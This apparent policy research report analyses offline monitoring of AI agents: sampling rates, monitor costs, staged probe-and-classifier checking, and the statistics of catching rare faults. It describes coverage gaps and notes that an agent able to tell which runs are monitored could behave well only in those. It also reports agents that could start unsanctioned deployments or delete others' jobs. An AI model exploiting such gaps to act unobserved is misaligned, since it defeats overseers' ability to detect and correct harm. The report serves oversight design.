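*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published enough for outsiders to assess the overall effectiveness of their offline monitoring. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on its offline monitoring. By the end of October, Google DeepMind had also described its system, according to Diario TI.

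GovAI proposes that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. It also proposes that they stage realistic attacks on their own systems and publish how many reach a human reviewer and how many the reviewer then escalates. Companies would also report the time between an attack and its detection, which was about seven months for the fourth break-in.

Anthropic's sampling rates go part of the way towards the first proposal. They show how much of each kind of traffic the monitors sample, but not how much traffic of each kind there is. The overall share is a weighted average:

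overall share = sum over all types of (type's share of output × share of that type checked)

Suppose the monitor that reads prompts covers half of the tokens from common agent scaffolds and 0.2% of all other tokens. If the common scaffolds produce 95% of all tokens, the monitor covers 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 0.2%, or about 48%, of the total. If they produce 60%, it covers about 30%, and if they produce 20%, about 10%. The published rates are consistent with all three results.

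Under the same formula, coverage could fall without outsiders noticing. If staff moved their work from the common scaffolds to newer tools that the company samples at 0.2%, the overall share could drop from 48% to 30% while the published April and August rates stayed the same. Anthropic argues that monitors cover most of its high-risk internal use, but Diario TI notes that the company doesn't publish percentages for this.

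Outside reviewers with private access know more, but they can't always publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information on how they monitor agents. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the opportunity to start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, which suggests that a meaningful amount of activity escaped review. The companies could remove non-public details from the published version and could leave the exercise at any point without anyone being told. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

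METR's later review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower. It relied only on the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusion. According to Diario TI, they think the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, not because of the safeguards, and that coverage is thinner in some areas. Such a review can test whether the report's reasoning is consistent, but it can't establish whether the sampling rates are right. Anthropic has since announced arrangements that give independent evaluators more access.

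## What does it cost to have AI check everything?

Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.2% of some agent traffic, though in principle it could have read all of it. The usual reason for checking only a sample is cost. A monitor runs on the same kind of chips as the agents it watches, so each check uses computing power that could have produced more output. Whether automated checking can keep up depends largely on how much computing power each check takes.

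### Checking as a share of spending on output

Let *G* be what a company spends on producing output in a given period. The *cost ratio*, *r*, is the cost of checking an output divided by the cost of producing it. If the company checks a share *s* of its output, measured by cost, then

cost of checking = *s* × *r* × *G*

If checking output costs 20% as much as producing it, a company that spends $10 million on output pays $1 million to check half of it and $2 million to check all of it. If output grows tenfold at the same prices, checking all of it costs $20 million, which is still a fifth of what the company spends on output. A company that can afford ten times the output can probably afford to check it all too.

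The strongest argument that AI checking can keep pace is that its cost can stay a fixed percentage of what a company spends on output. Ten times the output would need ten times as many human reviewers, and their wages don't fall when chips get cheaper. With AI checking, a company can run more copies of a monitor, and the progress that makes output cheaper usually makes the monitor cheaper too. If the price of running both models halves, *r* stays the same. Output can then grow at any speed without lowering the share checked, as long as the company keeps spending that percentage on checking.

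The formula also shows what share a company can check with a budget *B*:

*s* = *B* / (*r* × *G*), up to a maximum of 100%

In continuously compounded rates, the growth of *s* is the growth of *B* minus the growth of *G* and *r*. The share therefore falls when the checking budget grows more slowly than spending on output and the cost ratio combined. Growth in tokens matters only through what the tokens cost. Traffic through Google's model APIs grew about 4.6-fold in a year. If the price per token had halved over that year, spending on output would have grown 2.3-fold, and with an unchanged cost ratio the checking budget would have had to grow as much to keep up. If the budget had grown by only half, the share would have fallen to about 65% of its former level.

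### What sets the cost ratio

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors, one of the few published figures. The share varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its total computing it monitors this way, so monitoring could take up much less than 20% of the total.

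OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) gives an older figure, for customer traffic. It reports that a model that reasons about whether content breaks the company's safety rules had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the reasoning used up to about 19% as much compute as everything else, which is close to the 2026 figure. The two systems look for different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

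Checking costs less relative to generation partly because providers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small model that classifies content under a policy the developer supplies, costs $0.075 per million tokens read and four times as much, $0.30, per million written, according to OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* price listing. Suppose a model with this price ratio answers a 500-token question with a 500-token reply, and the monitor has the same prices. Producing the reply costs as much as reading 2,500 tokens. A monitor that reads both the question and the reply and writes a verdict of a few tokens costs about 41% of that. If it first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it costs 88%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, likewise estimate that monitoring every interaction with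 a comparably capable model could double the cost.

Agents change the calculation because most of their cost is already reading. HeadTopics' *COLM 2026 Study Reveals 85% of AI Agent Costs From Input Tokens* cites billing data that attribute about 85% of a typical session's cost to tokens read. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a high share is to be expected, since an agent rereads its record at every step. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, the agent processed about 5 million tokens to produce a transcript of 100,000. What a monitor has to read depends on when it reads:

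| When the monitor reads the transcript | Tokens it reads | Compared with what the agent processed | Longest wait before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 100,000 | 2% | The whole run |
| After every tenth step, from the beginning | 550,000 | 11% | 10 steps |
| After every step, from the beginning | 5.05 million | 100% | 1 step |

Having a monitor read the agent's work once, at the end, is very cheap, but by then the agent may have deleted the database. Providers can store text that the model has already processed and charge less for reusing it, which lowers the agent's own bill. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, the single reading at the end rises from 2% of that bill to about 17%. A monitor could instead read only the newest step each time, which would cost no more than one full reading and involve no wait, but it would miss harm that shows only in context.

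A model can't always read a long transcript in one pass. The small OpenAI model accepts at most 131,072 tokens at a time, so a run of 2 million tokens has to be split into at least 16 pieces, and the model may miss a harmful plan whose steps fall in different pieces.

The cost of checking depends most on how strong the monitor is. At the listed prices, the small model can read a 100,000-token transcript and write a 500-token verdict for about three quarters of a cent. Anthropic's agents seem to produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each were that long, checking them all would cost roughly $0.4 million to $0.8 million a week with the small model, and $19 million to $38 million with a monitor fifty times as expensive.

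Companies have reasons to pay for more than the cheapest monitor. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones consistently caught more attempts to get past a model's safeguards at the same false alarm rate. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that letting a weak monitor think for longer, which takes more computing, improves its detection when it watches a strong agent. Oversight can also raise the cost of producing output. The same researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the abilities of a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Whether the cost ratio has to rise as agents improve depends on how well weaker monitors can check them, which a later section covers.

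Storing the record and answering quickly also cost money. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that keeping and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and that the data sit with several companies that don't share them. According to TechRadar's *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?*, 57% of organisations in a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, worried that their telemetry (the operating data their systems send out) costs more than the infrastructure it describes. The survey covers monitoring of all kinds of computing, so it is weak evidence about the price of AI checks in particular.

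Faster checks use more energy because chips are most efficient when they serve many requests together. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a model of 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300 chip. Serving one user took 994 millijoules per token. Serving sixteen users at once took 347 millijoules per token, but each user waited three times as long for the next token. That wait is acceptable for an offline monitor but often too long for one that holds up an agent's next action, which may therefore use almost three times as much energy for the same verdict. The measurement covers only writing, which is a small part of most checks, and both researchers work for a start-up that is designing a competing chip.

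### Staged checking

Most output is harmless, and a cheap check can often recognise it as harmless. In *staged checking*, a cheap check examines all output and an expensive one examines only what the cheap one flags. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of the two checks as fractions of the cost of producing the output, and let *f* be the fraction of output that the first check passes on. Every output pays for the first check, and the fraction *f* pays for the second as well:

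total cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

If the first check costs 0.5%, the second costs 30%, and the first sends 2% of output to the second, the total cost is 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.1%. Running the second check on everything would cost 30%.

When harm is rare, *f* nearly equals the first check's false alarm rate. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and the first check flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Fewer false alarms would lower the cost, but not below 0.5%, because the first check still has to read every output.

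Staging the checks saves money but misses more harmful outputs, because the second check runs only on outputs the first one flags. If the first catches 90% of harmful outputs and the second catches 95% of those that reach it, the pipeline catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The expensive check alone would have caught 95%, so staging nearly triples the number of harmful outputs missed, from 5 in 100 to 14.5. Even a perfect second check would only bring the pipeline to 90%.

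The company can instead make the first check more sensitive. If it flags 10% of output and catches 98% of the harm, the total cost rises to 3.5% and the pipeline catches about 93%. Multiplying the share checked by the catch rate gives the *effective coverage*, the chance that a check flags a given harmful output. It allows a comparison with spending the same money on a random sample:

| Design | Cost, relative to producing the output | Effective coverage |
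|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on everything | 30% | 95% |
| Expensive check on a random 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Staged, 2% passed on | 1.1% | 85.5% |
| Staged, 10% passed on | 3.5% | 93% |

For the same money, staging catches about 24 times as much harm as the sample does. The figures are invented, and the result depends on having a first check that is both cheap and sensitive. Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented attempt by a company to build one.

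### Anthropic's classifiers, from 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic built its *constitutional classifiers* to stop people from getting help with weapons from its models. The classifiers train on example conversations that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, one classifier read the user's request and another scored the reply token by token so that it could stop the reply midway. Anthropic made both from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons.

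The researchers estimated that the pair added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet, based on a random sample of queries to Anthropic's Claude.ai service and the costs per token, and assuming an efficient implementation. In a test on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned to block as much as possible, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then lengthened the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds for blocking. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's subject, which covered biological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of a sample of the testers' earlier attacks than the prototype did, although nobody had designed those attacks to defeat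 the newer version.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. This improved protection but cost 50% more. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, about a third of the size, which passed around 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

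In the last step they replaced the cheap classifier with a *probe*. A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, run as a separate classifier, would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

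In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines both scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The researchers compared the four designs by computing cost, by the share of ordinary traffic they refused, and by how often hired testers found a serious way past them:

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million test queries |
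|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cost formula reproduces these savings. Suppose the stronger classifier in the third design uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The first-stage classifier uses a third of a unit and passes on 10% of exchanges, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Using a probe as the first stage instead takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the total to about 0.055 units. This eightfold reduction also matches the paper. Some of the savings came from updating the stronger classifier, which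 had already cut its compute use by a factor of three.

The 5.5% and the 0.05% come from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without controlling what users saw. It would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent to the second stage, so the second stage cleared nearly all the probe's false alarms.

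The figures on bypasses are much weaker evidence than those on cost. Testers found 13 serious bypasses in the first design, two in the second, five in the third and one in the last. Apart from the improvement on the first design, these differences could easily be chance, but the cheapest design showed no sign of being worse. Staging lowered the catch rate in the invented example, but here the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so combining their scores can catch harm that the classifier alone would miss.

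Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an extra cost of roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 23.7% is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% is what the new system would add to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. A classifier that adds 23.7% to the cost of one model adds under 5% to the cost of a model five times as expensive. The table compares the classifiers with each other, and the fall from 100 to 3.5 shows that most of the saving is real.

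The 1% covers checks for only a narrow set of harms, and checking for more costs extra. Further probes are nearly free because they can all use the same activations, but each sends some traffic to an expensive second stage. If probes for twenty kinds of harm each sent 5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, the company would pay for as many classifier runs as there are exchanges. Checking for ordinary mistakes is harder still. To tell whether an answer about tax law is correct, a monitor may have to work out the answer itself, which would cost about as much as producing the original answer.

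### How far activation monitors can cut costs

Google DeepMind has had similar results. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems, so false alarms are hard to avoid. The best probes performed about as well as full Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

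Unlike Anthropic's, their staged system lets the probe decide alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. With the language model judging about 8% of cases, the system made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In another comparison, it beat the language model at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The cost formula implies that the language model read only about 2% of the material.

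Older work found smaller savings. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), combining probes with language-model monitors typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies staging inside the probe. A simple calculation handles the easy cases, and the probe adds more complex terms only when it is uncertain. This often matched the accuracy of the full calculation with little more computation than the simplest one.

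The price of probes doesn't reflect their weaknesses. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a harmful passage. This matters for agents, whose transcripts are much longer than chat conversations. Using the highest score instead of the average helped. Training on long prompts achieved similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

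A probe also needs access to the model's activations. Developers have this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines, but a bank that uses a closed model through an API does not. Unless the developer offers probes as a service, the bank has to pay for a separate monitor that reads text.

OpenAI's layered monitoring also begins with activation monitors, but it still uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Its later stages use more and more computing to search suspicious cases for data theft, destructive behaviour and unauthorised access. An investigator that rereads a whole run several times can use more computing than the run itself. If it uses twice as much, and the first stage passes on a tenth of the activity, the investigations add 20%. OpenAI hasn't published the real values, but this example shows how the total can be high even when the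 first stage uses little computing. OpenAI's system also searches much more broadly than Anthropic's, which adds 1%, and it covers longer records.

### Prices and scarce chips

Falling token prices help companies pay for both AI output and the checks on it. Business spending on AI has slowed while token use has kept growing, according to data from the expense management company Ramp in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this mainly to competition between the large AI companies, which has pushed down token prices. A monitor that runs on one of these companies' models gets cheaper along with the agents it checks.

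The cost of checking still rises relative to the cost of output if output gets cheaper faster than checking does. Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to make the company's Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a monitor costs 5% as much as an agent, and the agent becomes ten times cheaper while the monitor's cost stays the same, the monitor then costs 50% as much as the agent. Some of Meta's saving may come from better use of chips, which would make a monitor cheaper too, but some may come from things a monitor doesn't use, such as the separate virtual machine each Muse agent runs on.

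Hardware could push the ratio the other way. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip that holds a small model entirely in its own memory, and estimate that a monitor on it would reach a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as on the B300. Nobody has manufactured the chip, so these figures come from simulation. In simulation, using the chip to draft text for large models also sped them up by up to 6.6 times, so it could make output cheaper as well as checks.

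Money matters less when companies can't buy enough chips. Meta hasn't launched Muse worldwide because the agent needs so much computing, and OpenAI and others offer their agents only to paying customers. If a company's chips are fully occupied, checking everything with a cost ratio *r* cuts its output to 1/(1 + *r*) of what it was. The company loses about 1% of its output at a ratio of 1%, a sixth at 20%, and half if the monitor uses as much computing as the agent.

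A company can therefore always check everything if it accepts less output, and OpenAI has shown some willingness to do so. In September 2026 it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Monitoring uses compute on every request, so the company has to keep choosing between monitoring and selling more output.

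## When is checking a sample enough?

A company can estimate how often its AI systems go wrong, or find out that a fault exists, by checking a sample of their output. The number of checks it needs for this hardly depends on how much output it produces. To catch one particular harmful output, however, it needs to check a large share of the total. A company whose checks grow more slowly than its output can therefore estimate its error rates more precisely every year and still catch a smaller share of the errors.

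### Estimating how often something goes wrong

Suppose a company picks *n* outputs at random, checks them and finds nothing wrong. If the true fault rate is *p*, each output has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the chance that all *n* are clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*) when *p* is small

The higher the fault rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. At some rate, a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time, and the company can rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

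highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when a study reports no complications. If 100 operations produce no complications, the true rate could still be 3%. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

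By this rule, 100,000 clean checks put the fault rate below 0.003%. The formula doesn't include the volume of output, which matters only when the sample is a large part of it. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, a company needs 45 clean checks if it has produced 100 outputs, 57 if it has produced 1,000, and 59 if it has produced a million or a billion. Financial auditors rely on the same fact. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, advises that the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless there are very few items. In the standard's example, 60 clean items are enough to support concluding that the rate is no higher than 5%.

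AI checkers miss some faults, so more checks are needed. If a checker catches a fraction *c* of faults and the fault rate is *p*, it flags a random output for a real fault with probability *c* × *p*. After *n* clean checks, the highest plausible fault rate is then 3/(*cn*). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues used this reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) to plan how many transcripts to examine for faults in AI tests. Ruling out a 5% fault rate takes 59 clean transcripts with a perfect checker, and 119 with one that catches half the faults.

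The calculation also requires a person to confirm every flag. Otherwise, false alarms limit how low a fault rate anyone can measure. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 false alarms. A real fault rate of 0.003% would add only two or three flags, which would be impossible to detect among the false alarms.

Even a low fault rate can mean many faults. At 0.003%, a billion outputs would contain 30,000, so 100,000 clean checks can't rule out tens of thousands of faults. That figure is an upper limit, and the likely number is lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations as if they were cautious estimates. It proposes combining the sample with what people already know about the rate, but the result then depends on the starting assumption.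 If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 100,000 clean checks is about 10,000 faults in a billion outputs. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, leads to about 5,000.

Anthropic's staff fully read about 50 transcripts a week. If they chose them at random and found no faults for a year, those 2,600 transcripts would put the fault rate below about 0.12%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean as many as 58,000 faulty ones every week. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, staff choose from transcripts that monitors have already flagged. Even this limit therefore doesn't apply, because reading flagged transcripts can't show how many faults the monitors miss.

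Knowing the error rate is enough for some decisions. A company can use it to compare two models, to notice that a chatbot's answers are getting worse, or to decide whether a travel assistant is accurate enough. It is not enough when a single failure would be a disaster. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that tests before release typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor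 of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model would be to write it. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling takes 30,000 harmless answers just to rule out a rate that high. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk of a request the tester has chosen, so it can't replace checks on what customers actually ask.

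### Discovering a fault that recurs

Some faults happen again and again, such as a coding agent that sometimes writes passwords into its logs. The company mainly needs to find out that this happens, because it can then fix the cause. On average,

expected detections = catch rate × fault rate × number of checks

The share checked doesn't appear here either. Take the invented company from earlier, whose output grew from 1 million to 512 million in three years while its checks grew from 100,000 to 6.4 million. Suppose one output in a million has the fault and the catch rate is 0.8. At the start, the company expects 0.08 detections and has about an 8% chance of at least one. Three years later, it expects about five detections and has a 99% chance of at least one, although the share checked has fallen from 10% to 1.25%.

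The share of output checked still determines how much damage the fault does before a check catches it. Each occurrence has an *s* × *c* chance of being caught, so the fault occurs 1/(*sc*) times on average, up to and including the first one caught. That is 12.5 times when the share is 10%, and 100 times when it is 1.25%. At the lower share, the company finds the fault at an earlier date, but after it has harmed more people. This matters much more for a leaked password than for a misplaced comma.

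Human checks can also find a fault this way if it is common. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the staff responsible to explain them. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work they approve, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposal is meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which a few dozen audits can reveal however much code the company produces. The audits would probably miss a single badly understood change.

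### Catching one particular event

If an agent is about to delete a customer's records, knowing that such deletions are rare doesn't help the customer. The chance that a check catches this deletion is the effective coverage. If 2% of output is checked and a check catches 80% of the errors it examines, that chance is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%. Doubling the number of checks doesn't improve it if output doubles too.

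If the same kind of event happens *k* times, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s* × *c*)^*k*

| Share checked | Chance of catching one event | Chance of catching at least one of 50 | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 8% | 98% | 36 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 55% | 186 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 8% | 1,871 |

Checking a 2% sample works reasonably well for noticing repeated behavior, but it is a very poor way to stop a single incident. At 0.2%, the rate at which Anthropic sampled some of its agents' traffic, even behavior repeated 50 times would usually go unnoticed.

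### When the calculations fail

All these figures assume that the company picks outputs at random, that events and checks are independent of each other, and that the fault rate stays the same. Real systems break each of these assumptions, usually in ways that make a sample look more reassuring than it is.

In a random sample, every output has a known chance of being selected. Output that a company doesn't log can't be selected, as with the Anthropic employee whose agents deleted other people's jobs. A sample can also become predictable. An agent that could tell which runs the monitor reads could behave well in those and badly in the rest, and even a very large sample would then miss the bad behaviour.

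Independence fails when events come in clusters. The 55% chance of catching at least one of 50 repeats holds only if the sampler chooses each one separately. If all 50 happen inside one agent run and the company samples whole runs, the chance is only about 2%, because the monitor reads either the whole run or none of it. Independence also fails when a monitor misses the same kind of fault every time. A catch rate of 0.8 could mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each event, or that it always catches four out of five kinds of fault and never catches the fifth. In the second case, a given fault has a 20% chance of never being caught, even if the company checks everything, so no number of repeats brings the chance of discovery up to 95%.

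The fault rate can change overnight when a company updates its model. If 90,000 of the 100,000 clean checks came before the update, only 10,000 apply to the new model, and the highest plausible rate is 0.03% instead of 0.003%. Users' queries can change as well. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble real ones, and note that even data from a trial release can't account for later changes.

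Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took one answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when they took 10,000 answers to each, 74% produced at least one.

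A new setting is even harder to check by sampling, because the sample may contain almost no outputs from it. Suppose 1% of a company's billion outputs come from agents that have just begun to handle payments. A random sample of 100,000 outputs would include about 1,000 from these agents. If none of those had a fault, the agents' fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 faulty outputs, which is as many as the upper limit for the whole company. If the agents began work after the company drew its sample, the sample would give no direct information about them.

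### Spending checks where the stakes are high

A company can get more from the same budget by checking dangerous output more often, which is known as *risk-weighted sampling*. The expected benefit of a check is

fault rate × catch rate × harm that the check can avert

Suppose a company produces 10 million outputs and can afford 200,000 checks, all at the same price. Of these outputs, 100,000 are high-stakes, such as payments, and a fault in one does $10,000 of harm. The other 9.9 million are low-stakes, and a fault in one does $10 of harm. The fault rate is one in 1,000 for both, so there are 100 high-stakes faults and 9,900 low-stakes ones. With a catch rate of 0.8, a check on high-stakes output catches $8 worth of harm on average, and a check on low-stakes output catches less than a cent. The company could divide its checks like this:

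| How the company spends 200,000 checks | High-stakes faults caught (of 100) | Low-stakes faults caught (of 9,900) | Harm from the faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of everything | 1.6 | 158 | $17,600 |
| All high-stakes output, and 1% of the rest | 80 | 80 | $800,800 |
| All high-stakes output twice | 96 | 0 | $960,000 |
| All high-stakes output once and 90% of it twice, plus 10,000 random low-stakes outputs | 94 | 8 | $944,000 |

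Checking all the high-stakes output catches about 46 times as much harm as checking an even sample. Checking the high-stakes output twice catches still more, provided the second check doesn't miss the same faults as the first. The second check also halves the share of outputs checked, from 2% to 1%, so a company that tried to maximise the share it reports checking would choose a worse plan.

The last plan gives up about $16,000 compared with checking all high-stakes output twice, and is probably the best of the four. Without any checks on low-stakes output, the company would never learn that it had sorted its output wrongly. If the 10,000 random checks find no high-stakes output, then, allowing for the catch rate, probably less than about 0.04% of the output sorted as low-stakes is actually high-stakes. That could still leave 3,700 dangerous outputs unchecked, so the company may want a larger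 random sample.

This kind of sampling suits agents because so few of their actions are irreversible. Anthropic found that the share among its customers was 0.8%. At that rate, a company that could check 2% of its agents' actions could check every irreversible one and have 60% of its checks left over. Other clues help decide how to use the rest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading transcripts with error messages, transcripts that nearly reached a length limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect auditors to need such clues when failures are rare, because a random sample would find the failures too slowly.

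If a company checks a larger share of its riskier output, the fault rate in its sample won't match its overall fault rate. Suppose it checks 100,000 high-stakes and 100,000 low-stakes outputs perfectly, and finds faults in 1% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. The average over all its checks is 0.55%. But if high-stakes output is only 1% of the total, the true rate is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.11%. The company has to estimate each group's faults separately and add them up, as the PCAOB requires of auditors who divide a company's accounts into groups.

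### Checks that come after the damage

The last column of the table shows the harm that the company could avert if it checked outputs before acting on them. With offline monitoring, it can undo only the harm that is still reversible. If staff can undo a tenth of the harm from a bad payment, checking every high-stakes output twice afterwards saves $96,000. Checking each one once beforehand, and holding the payment until the check is finished, saves $800,000.

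Late detection is still useful against faults that recur, because the company can stop the next one. How useful depends on the share checked and on how quickly staff act:

expected occurrences before the fault stops = 1/(*sc*) + occurrences per day × days between the first flag and the fix

If 2% of outputs are checked and a check catches the fault 80% of the time, the fault will occur about 62 times by the time it is first flagged. If it happens 20 times a day and staff take a week to read the flag and fix the cause, it will occur another 140 times. Doubling the share checked would avoid 31 of these roughly 200 occurrences. Fixing the fault within a day of the flag would avoid 120, and might well cost less.

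Some damage gets harder to repair the longer it goes unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues give the example of flaws in AI-written research code that end up in a trained model. Removing such a flaw means retraining the model, and the company may not be able to detect it in the finished model.

### Auditors, factories and network operators

Accountants, manufacturers and network engineers have long trusted methods that examine only a small part of a large volume of work. Financial auditing is probably the closest parallel to checking AI output, since auditors examine records of past events to judge a whole that is too large to read. The PCAOB's standard limits sampling in two ways that apply directly to AI. Auditors have to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error, for example an item so large that an error in it could distort the accounts by itself. They also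 have to sample from a source that could contain the error. Sampling a company's recorded debts can't reveal a debt it never recorded, so an auditor looks at later payments instead. Similarly, an AI company looking for agent runs it failed to log could start from network records or computing bills.

The comparison fails because auditors want to know whether the errors in an account add up to enough money to mislead investors. If a sample of every twentieth item contains $3,000 of overstatements, they multiply by 20 and compare the $60,000 with the amount they can tolerate. Errors that total less than that amount don't matter, and the company can correct the accounts before it publishes them. With AI output, a million good replies don't make up for one leaked database. The error rate that auditors tolerate is also far too high for AI output. In the standard's example, auditors accept a control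 that staff may have skipped 5% of the time, partly because a skipped control often does no harm and partly because they have other evidence. At that rate, a billion AI outputs would contain 50 million faults. According to the PCAOB (2024), auditors are using more software to analyse transactions, so they may come to rely less on samples.

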